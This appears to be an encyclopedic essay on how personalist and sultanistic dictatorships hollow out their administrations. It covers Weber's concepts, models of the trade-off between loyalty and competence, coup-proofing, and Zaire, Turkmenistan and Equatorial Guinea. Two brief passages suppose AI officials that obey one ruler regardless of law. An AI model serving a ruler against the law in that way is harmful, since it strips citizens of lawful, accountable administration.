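# Administrative decay under personalist and sultanistic regimes, and whether AI officials would prevent it

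## One-person rule and what it means for an administration to decay

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader, rather than a party, army or council, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Some such regimes last for decades while the government beneath the leader falls apart. Under Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, Saparmurat Niyazov in Turkmenistan and the Nguema family in Equatorial Guinea, public services deteriorated and trained people left, yet the ruler stayed in power. Administrative decay is the loss over time of trained staff, paid salaries, working rules, records and services in a state that once had them. A country that never had a rural health service may therefore have a weak administration without having a decayed one.

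Most of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who asked what distinguishes a public official from a ruler's servant.

### Weber's officials and the ruler's household

Weber's model of bureaucracy, published posthumously in *Economy and Society*, is an "ideal type", a deliberately exaggerated picture for comparison with real administrations, none of which matches it fully. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) summarise its core as a hierarchy of professional, disciplined public servants who follow impersonal rules and are appointed on merit.

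Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of the same work, gives the details. Each office has a defined area of responsibility and sits under a higher office, which supervises it and hears appeals. Candidates qualify by examination or diploma. Officials receive a fixed salary in money, usually with a right to a pension, and are promoted by seniority or achievement. They do not own their posts or the cash and equipment they use, and they must account for what they use. They put decisions in writing. They obey a superior only within his legal remit, because they owe obedience to the rules rather than to him personally. The head of the organisation also has only the powers that the rules give him.

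Under patrimonial rule, offices and revenues belong to the ruler's household rather than being separate public functions. The staff are the ruler's kinsmen, slaves, dependants and favourites. In the pure case, according to Weber, such a staff lacks areas of responsibility set by impersonal rules, a rational hierarchy, regular appointment and promotion, technical training as a normal requirement, and fixed salaries. The ruler hands out tasks and powers as he pleases, and everyone else gives way whenever he steps in personally. Some of his men eat at his table or draw on his stores. Others live off fees and taxes that he lets them keep, which gives them every reason to treat their offices as their own.

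Weber treated sultanism as the extreme case of patrimonialism. *A Theory of Sultanism*, by the political scientists Chehabi and Linz, quotes a different translation of his definition, in which both tend to arise when traditional rule develops "an administration and a military force which are purely personal instruments of the master". A patrimonial ruler claims full personal power but exercises it mainly within custom, while a sultanistic ruler acts mainly at his own discretion, though Weber drew no sharp line between the two.

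In the older English version of Weber's passage, sultanism sometimes looks completely bound by tradition but never is, while in the version Chehabi and Linz quote, it sometimes looks completely free of tradition but never is. Their version makes better sense because Weber has just defined sultanism by its freedom from traditional limits. They extend the idea to modern dictators, arguing that even the most arbitrary of them leaves some legal order in place.

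Weber thought bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of administration because it is precise, stable and predictable, both for the people who run it and for those who deal with it. He also saw that a ruler might dislike it, because officials accumulate expert knowledge and files that the ruler lacks. In the long run, Weber wrote, the trained permanent official usually gets his way over a minister who is not a specialist. In China, the need for men with a literary education limited the ruler's power by making him dependent on one social group. Weber used the term "patrimonial bureaucracy" for a hybrid in which the administration has a proper hierarchy and defined responsibilities, but slaves or dependants fill the posts.

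### Sultanism as a modern regime type

Scholars widely adopted Weber's concept of patrimonialism but neglected his concept of sultanism until the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz revived it. In the early 1950s Linz met Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile who wrote a dissertation at Columbia University on Rafael Trujillo's dictatorship in the Dominican Republic. In 1955 Galíndez told Linz that he feared for his life. Soon afterwards Trujillo had him abducted in New York and tortured to death. Franco's diplomats in the city had treated Galíndez with courtesy, even though he was a republican opponent of their regime. When Linz began to study Franco's Spain in the late 1950s, he found that it did not fit the model of totalitarian rule drawn from Hitler and Stalin, so he described it as a separate type, "authoritarian" rule. Trujillo's dictatorship fitted neither type, and Linz used Weber's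 term "sultanism" for it.

In Chehabi and Linz's account of modern sultanism, people serve the ruler out of fear and for rewards, with little belief in an ideology, a mission or his charisma. He uses power at his own discretion and feels no need to justify his decisions. He picks his own staff, often relatives, friends, business associates and men who carry out the regime's violence, and their authority depends entirely on their submission to him. He does not separate the public treasury from his private fortune. In Linz's authoritarian type, by contrast, the limits on a leader's power are poorly defined on paper but predictable in practice.

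The historian David Nicholls pointed out at a 1990 conference that Weber's sultans had outgrown tradition, whereas modern sultanistic rulers presided over "the decay or incomplete development of modern legal-rational authority". The modern rulers took over ministries, payrolls, constitutions and civil service rules, or at least the beginnings of them. Chehabi and Linz concede that the stricter term is "neosultanism", the extreme form of "neopatrimonialism", which is patrimonial practice inside a modern state. They keep "sultanism" because other scholars already used it.

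These regimes seldom start with a decayed administration. Trujillo, Reza Shah in Iran, the first Somoza in Nicaragua and Mobutu all began by strengthening the state after a period of disorder, and this centralisation later made personal control possible. Several rulers also brought in able technocrats. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti appointed well-regarded young ministers but soon dismissed a number of them, some because they "actually intended to fulfill the assignment". Areas of jurisdiction, channels of appeal and rules of promotion may survive on paper, and in some offices in practice, but the ruler and his friends keep overriding them. Chehabi and Linz measure how far a regime has gone in this direction by how heavily these surviving pockets of bureaucracy are attacked. In the most advanced cases the regime and the state fuse, and the next government inherits a state that barely functions.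 Weber, by contrast, thought that a true bureaucracy normally keeps working through revolution and foreign occupation.

### Sultanistic, neopatrimonial, personalist

The labels overlap a good deal. Chehabi and Linz call a regime neopatrimonial rather than sultanistic when its circle of clients is wider and its ruler has less discretion, and they admit borderline cases such as Alfredo Stroessner's Paraguay. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle classified almost all African regimes as neopatrimonial, while Richard Sandbrook found sultanism nearly everywhere on the continent. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan defend finer categories because, if regimes could only be democratic, authoritarian or totalitarian, 116 of the 125 countries in their count would be authoritarian, a category too broad to show much about how any of them might change.

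Some scholars also object to the word "sultanism", which they see as reflecting an orientalist prejudice. Weber called the Near East the classical home of sultanism, but recent research tends to reject the idea that the Ottoman Empire, the obvious example, was sultanistic in his sense. Jonathan Hartlyn proposed the term "discretionary neopatrimonialism" instead. Chehabi and Linz answer that a concept can be useful even if the case that inspired it fits badly, that Weber also applied the term to China, and that the sultanate was a secular office, so the word is not a slur on Islam. Their answer defends the concept better than the name, because it is odd to name a kind of rule after the sultans if they did not rule that way.

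Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, whose *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) is the standard quantitative treatment, speak of personalism instead, and they mean something narrower: how far a dictator has gathered power into his own hands at the expense of the inner circle around him. They score it from eight indicators:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus;
- whether he has created a paramilitary force loyal to himself;
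- whether he chooses the ruling party's executive committee;
- whether that committee merely approves his decisions;
- whether he controls appointments to high office;
- whether he has founded a new party to support him;
- whether he promotes officers for loyalty;
- whether he purges officers without a fair trial.

A statistical model combines the answers into one score for each regime in each year. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, finds that dictatorships vary over time along three dimensions (personalism, party dominance and military rule) and that none of them is just another measure of how democratic a country is. A one-party state can therefore become more personalist under one leader and less so under the next, which a fixed label would not show.

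Personalism, the narrower concept, has an advantage for studying decay. Corruption and broken administrative rules are part of the definition of a sultanistic regime, so finding that such regimes have bad administrations is partly circular. The personalism score measures the leader's hold on the elite, the party and the officers, but not whether clinics open or taxes are collected, so researchers can test whether personalist rule affects those outcomes. "Sultanistic" is still useful for describing extreme cases, while "personalist" works better for comparing many countries.

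### Capacity, and the two kinds of power

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its own decisions. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman tie it to the core tasks of modern states, which are defending the country, keeping internal order, providing basic economic infrastructure and raising revenue. They divide it into three parts.

Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, which requires a state to reach its people, keep information on them, employ trustworthy collectors and enforce payment. Coercive capacity is the force needed to protect the borders, keep order and contain rivals throughout the territory. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce, which requires competent staff, data, record-keeping and supervision. The three are closely correlated in the data. Hanson and Sigman note that an administration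 can work without fitting Weber's model of bureaucracy, so patrimonial staffing alone does not prove decay.

Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so they use proxies. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022) describes these: tax revenue, the share of it that comes from income tax (which is hard to collect without good records), whether a state takes a census and keeps civil registers, and how many post offices it runs. All of these can decline or lapse. When a state stops counting its people or publishing its statistics, historians can date that loss of capacity.

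Hanson and Sigman argue that a state's capacity should be kept separate from its choices about using it. Anyone who judges capacity by outcomes in society may mistake a government's decision not to use its powers for a lack of them. A village may have no doctor because the health ministry cannot send one or because the ruler does not care to. Under personal rule this distinction blurs, because years of neglect eventually leave the ministry unable to send one.

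In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of power, which explains how a ruler can be all-powerful and ineffective at once. Despotic power is the range of actions that those at the top of the state can take without regular negotiation with groups in society. Mann's example is the Red Queen of *Alice*, who can have anyone within reach beheaded on command. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Ancient emperors had little of it, so most of their subjects had little to fear from them once out of sight. A modern democracy can tax wages at source and enforce a ruling within the day almost anywhere, though its leaders cannot execute an opponent on a whim. Either power can be high or low regardless of the other, which gives Mann four types of state.

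| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Akkad, Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: roughly, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Mann equates the imperial type of state with Weber's patrimonial state. Such a state has its own agents but cannot reach far into society without the help of other powerful groups.

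A ruler can hold despotic power without infrastructural power because the two depend on different things. To command without contradiction, he needs the people near him to be unable or afraid to refuse, and a loyal guard and control of appointments in the capital may be enough for that. To carry out a decision in a distant province, he needs literate staff there who have money, records and transport and who will obey when he is not watching. Mann's list of the techniques behind infrastructural power includes the division of labour among state agencies, literacy, coinage and standard measures, and fast communication, none of which comes from the ruler's authority as such. Mann also suspected that despotism can weaken infrastructural power. He thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some of their reach into society this way, since neither mobilised its people in the Second World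 War as fully as Britain did.

Chehabi and Linz find the same unevenness in sultanistic regimes. The ruler's control of the press, or of his sources of income, may be close to totalitarian, while he leaves other areas of life alone. Somoza, for example, let the Indians of Nicaragua's Atlantic coast run their own affairs in practice. In Mann's terms, administrative decay under personal rule is a slide from the authoritarian category towards the imperial one, while the ruler's despotic power stays the same or grows.

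### Three cases

Mobutu ruled the former Belgian Congo, which he renamed Zaire in 1971, from November 1965 to May 1997. Belgium had governed the colony through a dense administration but kept the senior posts for Belgians. At independence in 1960 the country had fewer than thirty university graduates, and most Belgian officials left within months. Five years of mutiny, secession and rebellion followed, until Mobutu, the army's commander, took power in a coup. He was overthrown by a rebel force under Laurent-Désiré Kabila, backed by Rwanda and Uganda, which crossed the country in about seven months. Mobutu's army mostly did not fight. He fled, and died in Morocco in September 1997.

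Niyazov ran Turkmenistan from December 1985, when he became head of its Communist Party, until he died in office in December 2006. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, he inherited the full apparatus of a Soviet republic, including ministries and state schools and clinics that reached the rural districts. Literacy was nearly universal, and the country had very large reserves of natural gas. Moscow had made many of the important decisions, which now fell to Niyazov. He styled himself Türkmenbaşy, "head of the Turkmen", and became president for life in 1999. His health minister, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, succeeded him.

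One family has ruled Equatorial Guinea since its independence from Spain in October 1968. Francisco Macías Nguema won the pre-independence election and took over a small colony that was fairly prosperous for the region, with an economy of cocoa plantations and an administration that relied heavily on Spaniards. Most of the Spaniards left in 1969. Macías placed members of his clan in all the major posts. Chehabi and Linz cite estimates that he caused at least fifty thousand deaths and drove a third of the population into exile, and they describe the destruction of the country's educated class as comparable only to that under the Khmer Rouge. His nephew Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo overthrew him in August 1979, had him executed, and has been president ever since. Obiang took another seven-year term in November 2022.

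These rulers inherited unequal administrations, which affects what each case can prove. Turkmenistan had a fully staffed state, so its losses after 1991 are comparatively easy to see, although the end of Soviet subsidies and supply chains accounts for some of them. In the Congo, much of the damage came before Mobutu. Macías began with few trained staff from his own people and destroyed most of that small capacity. Obiang took over the state his uncle had ruined, and under him it did not so much decay as stay weak when it could have recovered.

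### AI officials

All of these rulers had to govern through people, who can be incompetent, steal, leave the country or plot. A ruler might instead govern through AI officials, meaning AI systems that do the work of civil servants, such as deciding cases, keeping records, collecting taxes or supervising others. An AI official might answer to a ministry and its rules, as Weber's bureaucrat does, or obey one person whatever the law says. The second arrangement would be close to what Weber called patrimonial bureaucracy, which has orderly offices and unfree staff.

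Hanson and Sigman distinguish ability from choice. The question of whether able and loyal officials would have prevented decay under a ruler like Mobutu therefore has two parts: whether he could have such officials, and whether he would use them to govern well.

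## Why rulers appoint the loyal over the able

Jean-Claude Duvalier's dismissal of ministers who meant to do their jobs looks self-defeating, because a ruler gains from a treasury that collects taxes and an army that can fight. The usual explanation is the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which a ruler chooses between able officials who could betray him and mediocre ones who depend on him. Formal models give two main reasons why able officials may be less loyal, even though ability does not itself make people disloyal. They are better at judging when a betrayal will succeed, and they have better prospects under the next ruler.

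### What an able official can see

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out the first of these reasons in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier was a chief minister in Muslim monarchies, and they use the word for any dictator's right-hand man. In outline, the ruler in their game first chooses how able a vizier to appoint. An outside enemy then appears, and the ruler cannot tell whether it is strong or weak. The vizier gets some indication of the enemy's strength, which is more accurate the abler he is. He then stands by the ruler or goes over to the enemy. The ruler can punish a vizier who betrayed him only if the ruler survives.

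An example with simpler payoffs than the paper's shows why accuracy in judging enemies matters. Suppose that loyal service is worth 10 to the vizier, a victorious enemy's reward for changing sides is worth 30, and execution after a failed betrayal is worth −100. Suppose also that one enemy in four is strong enough to win with the vizier's help. A mediocre vizier who cannot tell strong enemies from weak ones expects 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 100 = −67.5 from betrayal, so he stays loyal. An able vizier who can tell them apart joins only the strong ones, so he betrays the ruler in one plot out of four and gets 30 instead of 10 without risking execution.

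The mediocre vizier in this example would stay loyal until about 85 per cent of enemies were strong. Fear of punishment deters him because he might misjudge an enemy's strength. Even a harsher punishment would not deter the able vizier, because he betrays the ruler only when the ruler will soon be unable to punish anyone.

Weak rulers therefore have more reason to appoint mediocre viziers. When few enemies are strong, an able vizier has few good chances to defect, and the ruler can use his talents at little risk. As the ruler's position weakens, those chances multiply, but a mediocre vizier still does not dare to take them. One of the two economists later wrote in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) that able subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner, so a leader who feels insecure, or who fears what awaits him after he leaves office,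 puts more weight on loyalty.

### Why the ruler cannot simply pay for loyalty

In the example above, the ruler could keep the able vizier by matching the enemy's 30. He would have to promise to pay after the danger has passed, because a vizier paid in advance could still defect. The value of that promise depends on the ruler's chance of surviving to keep it. If the vizier expects the ruler to survive a strong enemy half the time even with his help, a promised 30 is worth 15 to him, and the ruler has to promise 60. If the chance is one in five, the ruler has to promise 150. The weaker the ruler is, the more he must promise, and the able vizier is the person best able to see how weak he is. The enemy must also win to keep his promise, but the vizier makes that more likely by joining him.

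Even a ruler who survives a plot may not reward the man who saved him, because no court can hold him to his word and he needs the man less once the plot has failed. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) cites the economist Roger Myerson for the point that personalist dictators may struggle to commit to rewarding those who protect them in a crisis. Egorov and Sonin stress that rewards depend on the ruler's willingness to keep his promises, and punishments on his survival.

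### When mediocrity is worth its price to the ruler

A ruler may prefer a less able official who is less likely to betray him. Suppose, using invented figures, that an able official yields 100 and betrays the ruler with a probability of 0.10, while a mediocre one yields 60 and betrays him with a probability of 0.02. If either betrays him, the ruler loses that official's output and also loses power, which is a loss of L to him. The able official is then worth 0.90 × 100 − 0.10L, or 90 − 0.10L, and the mediocre one is worth 0.98 × 60 − 0.02L, or 58.8 − 0.02L. The two are worth the same when 0.08L = 31.2, so the ruler prefers the mediocre official if L is greater than 390.

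At a cost of 400, the ruler gains only 0.8 by choosing the mediocre official, while expected output falls from 90 to 58.8, about a third. He can therefore impose a large loss on the country for a very small gain for himself. The threshold also changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Situation | Able official's expected value before the cost of losing power | Mediocre official's expected value before that cost | Cost of losing power above which the ruler prefers mediocrity |
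|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 90 | 58.8 | 390 |
| Both risks of betrayal double | 80 | 57.6 | 140 |
| The ruler values only half of the output | 45 | 29.4 | 195 |
| Both changes together | 40 | 28.8 | 70 |

How much a ruler has to lose by leaving power depends on what he has done. One who can retire to a villa abroad has less to lose than one who expects a firing squad, which is how Macías died. In an unpublished paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) model a ruler who has more to lose the longer he stays in office. Repression makes him safer for the moment but raises what he stands to lose later, which leads him to put more weight on loyalty than on competence. Bad decisions then lead to more repression, and repression to more bad decisions. In the arithmetic used here, a ruler may start below the threshold of 390, appoint technocrats, and pass it after some years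 of jailing and killing opponents. That would fit the several sultanistic rulers who began by strengthening the state.

Low competence can also outlast the ruler who caused it. Lagerlöf's *A Dynamic Theory of Competence, Loyalty and Stability in Dictatorships* models a series of ruling dynasties, each of which may purge its predecessor's able administrators and install its own loyalists. In the model, competence can fluctuate around a low level for a long time, though a society can eventually escape.

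An army commander or a head of the secret police can bring a ruler down, but the director of a provincial health service almost certainly cannot. Because an able director and a mediocre one both pose almost no threat, the ruler should prefer the able one, however much he fears losing power. The trade-off between loyalty and ability therefore explains mediocrity in the army, the security services and the inner cabinet, but much less directly a clinic without a trained nurse. It may affect the clinic indirectly, because a mediocre minister has his own reasons to keep an able deputy out of the ministry. The ruler may also care so little about health services that he fills their posts as favours.

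### Officials with nowhere else to go

The political scientist Alexei Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, finds a similar trade-off using a different model, a game played over many periods. In each period, the dictator hires a subordinate who is either competent or incompetent at a task such as running economic policy. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, a later one may hire people who are out of work at the time.

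Mediocre officials have more to lose than able ones when a ruler falls, because they are less likely to get a similar post under the next ruler. Suppose a post is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and that after a change of ruler an able official has a 60 per cent chance of getting a similar post, against 10 per cent for a mediocre one. The able official's expected loss from the ruler's fall is then 40, and the mediocre official's is 90. The mediocre official has more than twice as much reason to defend the ruler, even though he has no special knowledge of plots and no enemy has offered either of them a bribe.

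In Zakharov's model, dictators who care more about economic performance hire more competent subordinates and have shorter tenures. Dictators hire incompetent subordinates more often when competence brings less benefit. They also do so when they give more weight to the future, because loyal subordinates help them stay in power longer. Long tenures are therefore not associated with better economic performance. Mobutu's 31 years in power are consistent with this, though one case cannot confirm the model.

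Zakharov's trade-off between loyalty and competence exists only if at least some rulers value competence. Able officials are less loyal because a future ruler may want them. If every ruler chose mediocre officials, able ones would have no better prospects than anyone else and would be just as loyal.

The two models differ on which abilities threaten a ruler. By Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, the threat is skill at judging political strength, so a brilliant hydraulic engineer who lacks it is safe to employ. By Zakharov's reasoning, any skill that a successor would value makes an official less loyal to the present ruler, so the engineer is a risk too. Zakharov's model therefore better explains why mediocrity might spread from the palace to the technical ministries.

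They also differ on how competence relates to a ruler's time in office. In Egorov and Sonin's model, secure rulers can risk appointing able officials, so able cabinets should appear under rulers who are likely to last. In Zakharov's, able officials shorten the ruler's tenure, so able cabinets should appear under rulers who fall early. The two models can therefore give different predictions for an old and frail dictator with many victims. Zakharov's suggests he will appoint able officials if he no longer cares much about the future, because extra years in power matter little to him. Egorov and Sonin's suggests he will appoint loyal ones if he fears what his successors will do to him.

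Neither model lets the ruler do without a right-hand man, and in both the main decision is whether that man defends him. A newer model by Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach changes this. Gehlbach describes it in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, a preview of a paper still in progress. The ruler may now choose to have no right-hand man. If he appoints one, the threat comes from that man himself, who may stage a coup and become the next ruler, with the same problem of whom to appoint.

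Some rulers have no regular right-hand man. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, often served as his own defence minister. A ruler is likely to go without a deputy if he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power, or if power brings such large rents that any agent would be tempted to seize them. Most rulers recruit someone neither too able nor too dull, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very able rulers can work with very able agents, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. Gehlbach calls such partnerships the exception, since they also need the right agent to be available at the right time.

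Amin's case is the most relevant to administrative decay. If large rents discourage a ruler from appointing anyone able, oil may weaken an administration even when it brings in enough money to pay for a good one.

### What the appointment records show

A direct test would require knowing how able and loyal each candidate was and how threatened the ruler felt. Dictatorships rarely disclose this, so researchers have used substitute measures.

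Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, studied cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa after independence, which makes theirs the evidence closest to Mobutu's Zaire. They assume that a more experienced minister is worth more to the leader but is also more dangerous to him in a coup. They estimate that a minister's risk of dismissal rises at first, so most ministers soon lose the leader's support, and that it drops once a minister is fully entrenched in the regime. They argue that leaders' concern for their own survival explains much of the widespread lack of competence in African governments.

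This test concerns dismissals and measures experience, not talent. An ordinary employer who needs time to identify bad recruits would also dismiss few people at first, more later, and then few of those who remained. This pattern is therefore consistent with a fear of coups but does not prove it.

Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel come closer to measuring ability in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020). They used biographical data on all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983 to compare secret police members with the rest. Officers with weak records were stuck in the hierarchy, faced discharge, and were more likely to join the secret police to rescue their careers. This supports Zakharov's argument about prospects, since people with poor alternatives took on work that others avoided. But these officers joined because of their own career worries,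 not because a ruler preferred weak men. Argentina was also under a military junta for most of the period, so the finding does not depend on one-person rule.

The largest set of appointments comes from *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022), which covers more than 10,000 in China's People's Liberation Army. Mattingly treats an officer's personal ties as a sign of loyalty and his combat experience as a sign of competence, and compares periods of domestic and foreign threat. Chinese leaders generally try to balance the two, but personal ties matter especially when the threat is domestic, and combat experience matters only when the threat is foreign. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reran the analysis on Mattingly's data and reproduced all the main results.

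A rerun like this can catch errors in the calculations, but it doesn't test whether the two signs are good ones. Combat experience is an increasingly awkward measure of competence in an army that last fought a large war in 1979. In *How Xi commands the guns*, an interview with Lizzi Lee, Mattingly said the response to foreign threats was to emphasise professionalism, and especially combat experience, "a little more".

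His follow-up study, the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, covers more than 12,000 appointments. It shows that under Hu Jintao, who led China until 2012, a career tie to a general on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, strongly predicted promotion. Such ties matter far less under Xi Jinping. Mattingly also told Lee that the regime had promoted many generals with ties to Xi when it wanted to put loyalty first. These findings suggest that loyalty to Xi has partly replaced loyalty to rival patrons in the army.

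Cross-national work has not yet isolated the mechanism. Blattman and colleagues list loyal but incompetent subordinates among several reasons why personalist regimes might perform badly. They examine outcomes including investment, school enrolment, tax revenue and conflict, but not the ability of appointees. Their sources for the idea are Egorov and Sonin's papers, Zakharov's article and Mingcong Pan's *Personalization and Its Governance Consequences in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025), a study of China that they list as an unpublished manuscript. Evidence therefore remains limited for the regimes that the theory most concerns. Two of the three main tests come from a junta and a one-party state, and the African test cannot separate ministers' talent from their experience.

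### When the trade-off weakens

A foreign threat changes the ruler's calculation because an incompetent general can also make him lose power. Suppose the able and the mediocre official are generals facing an invasion. The able one has a 0.05 probability of losing the war and the mediocre one 0.15, and defeat would bring the ruler down. The ruler then stays in power with a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 under the able general and 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833 under the mediocre one. The able general gives him both more output and more safety, so he is the better choice however much the ruler fears losing power. Mattingly's result on combat experience fits this.

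Hitler's last months show that even an extreme foreign threat does not always lead a ruler to appoint the able. According to the Moscow Times column, he replaced professional commanders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. By then no general could have won the war, so he had little to gain from competence, and able officers could see that he was finished. Some had tried to kill him in July 1944. By Zakharov's logic, a foreign threat makes an able general loyal only if he expects to lose everything along with the ruler. If the invader would keep professional officers in their posts, such a general may prefer defeat to a hard defence of the ruler.

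A ruling party that vets appointments can also weaken the trade-off between loyalty and ability. Qingjie Zeng sets out the theory that party institutions help make a dictator's promise to share power with other elites credible, because they prevent him from abusing it. An official who expects promotion from a party that will outlive its leader can rely on that promise even if the leader may fall. A leader who can expect to retire safely also has less to lose if he is removed, which weakens the reason described above for preferring loyal officials. The official's loyalty then goes mainly to the party, and he may be no more devoted to the leader.

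David Bulman's analysis of China's provincial leadership offers some support. In his account, Beijing tolerates a significant number of locally rooted officials in provinces that are complicated to govern, even important ones. When it sends in loyalists to reassert control in a crisis, it does so "in a balanced manner". This protection disappears as power becomes personal, because a leader who picks the party's executive committee and controls appointments to high office has taken over the vetting.

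A ruler may be able to get both loyalty and ability by appointing able officials who have no following of their own. In a master's thesis, Guanhong Liu uses the term "weak experts" for Chinese officials with solid professional expertise but weak ties to former top leaders. Provinces under them produced more high-tech patents and used government funding more efficiently, and these officials also praised Xi's ideological campaigns more. The praise is thin evidence of loyalty, since it takes little effort and an official without a patron has every reason to offer it. The idea is much older, since the staff of Weber's patrimonial bureaucracy also had no independent standing. AI officials might offer a ruler another way to get both loyalty and ability.

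A ruler who does not have to choose between loyalty and competence may still not govern better. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, models an autocrat who divides limited resources between economic development and his own security. He benefits from development whether or not he stays in power, but he values additional development more if he loses office and the income that comes with it. As he becomes more secure, he gives less weight to that possibility. If no institution limits his time in office, additional resources can therefore lead him to spend so much more on security that development falls. Zakharov notes that a competent appointee can have the same effect, because the autocrat can use the improvement to make his regime safer without giving up much economic growth.

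## How rulers keep their own administration weak

The loyalty–competence trade-off concerns single appointments, but a whole ministry can threaten a ruler even when its head is mediocre. The staff of a working finance ministry want their budget, promotions and rules to outlast any one president. They know things the ruler does not, such as who pays tax and where the money went, and Weber saw such knowledge as a source of officials' power. The ministry also has a following, since thousands of people owe it their jobs and traders in every district depend on its decisions. Anyone who wanted to replace the ruler would find much of what he needed there, including money, transport and staff used to carrying out orders.

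Reno (1997), in *Sovereignty and Personal Rule in Zaire*, writes that Mobutu had this fear because he believed that bureaucracies acquire interests and powers of their own. The Congo's early history gave him grounds for it. Katanga, the southern mining province he later renamed Shaba, broke away in 1960 with its own government and army, and Reno notes that some state bureaucracies had tended to become vehicles for secession. When foreign partners could run the mines for him, Mobutu no longer needed such bureaucracies and abandoned them. This fits the fear, but greed could also explain it, because he could not spend on himself what a ministry had already spent.

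In *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988), the political scientist Joel Migdal called this pattern the "politics of survival". He was describing states with little hold over their people, where landlords, chiefs and local bosses control what villagers need to live. A leader needs strong agencies to displace these strongmen and to organise popular support, but until he has that support, a strong agency could overthrow him. Sutherland's *Concepts Migdal* lists removing officials among the methods such leaders use to stop an agency from becoming strong enough to challenge them. In its summary of Migdal's book, the research service GSDRC writes that the leadership has then "pulverised the very arms of the state" that could have mobilised the population.

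Migdal's argument applies even to rulers who are not trying to enrich themselves. His cases include Egypt under Nasser, who wanted to change the countryside. The damage also spreads to lower levels of the administration through what Migdal called a "triangle of accommodation" between politicians, local strongmen and the officials who carry out policy. A district officer who may lose his post at any time has little reason to oppose a landlord who will still be there next year.

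### Reshuffles and second chances

The simplest technique is to move officials before they settle in. For three decades in the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo moved senior officials to different posts almost every year, according to histories cited in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003). He also kept signed, undated resignation letters from all government employees, and some arrived at work to learn that he had filled in the date. Between 1942 and 1947, the 19-member Senate had 32 resignations and the 42-member House had 139.

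Moving ministers every year keeps them from building a following, but it also keeps them from learning the work. If a minister has an even chance of losing his post each year, his chance of still being there when a three-year programme to train nurses ends is one in eight. He is therefore unlikely to get credit for starting it, whereas he can take a bribe immediately. His staff learn to put off difficult work until the next minister arrives. The historian Richard Turits, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, called confusion within the state "an almost inevitable by-product" of Trujillo's system.

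The Dominican economy nevertheless seems to have grown under Trujillo, although no reliable national accounts exist for the period, so reshuffling officials does not by itself ruin a country. By the end of his rule, Trujillo's family controlled almost 80 per cent of industrial production and his firms employed about 45 per cent of the workforce. He therefore had a direct interest in keeping production going, whatever happened in the ministries.

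A ruler who constantly dismisses ministers risks a problem, because they may join the opposition. Trujillo and Mobutu both dealt with this by letting many of the disgraced return to office. A former minister who hopes for another post keeps quiet and courts the president, as do men still waiting for their first. The main harm to the administration is that punishment no longer depends on conduct. Where nearly everyone in government steals, the ruler can bring a true charge of corruption against almost anyone and drop it when the man repents. Auditors learn that their findings matter only when the president has already turned against the person accused.

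### Rival agencies and parallel guards

A ruler can also give several agencies the same task, so that none of them can do it without the others' knowledge. This arrangement is most common in the security services. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, defines his subject as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and he finds five of them in all three countries:

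- the ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to him by family, ethnicity or religion;
- he creates an armed force parallel to the regular army;
- he sets up several security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, which watch the army and one another and report to him separately;
- he encourages technical expertise in the regular army;
- he finds the money for all this.

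Overlapping agencies let the ruler check each one's reports against the others', but they also make each agency worse at its job. An agency gains when its rival fails, so it withholds what it knows, and no single office has a complete file. When something goes wrong, each can blame another. In a civilian ministry, the same arrangement leaves nobody clearly responsible for a road or a hospital.

A parallel guard, stationed near the palace and outside the army's chain of command, makes a coup harder. Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups Quinlivan discusses, described a coup as the capture of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters must act quickly and in small numbers. With a separate guard in place, a few colonels are no longer enough, because they must win over the guard or fight it. The regular army is weaker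 as a result, because the guard usually gets the best men and equipment, and units that exist to watch each other train together badly.

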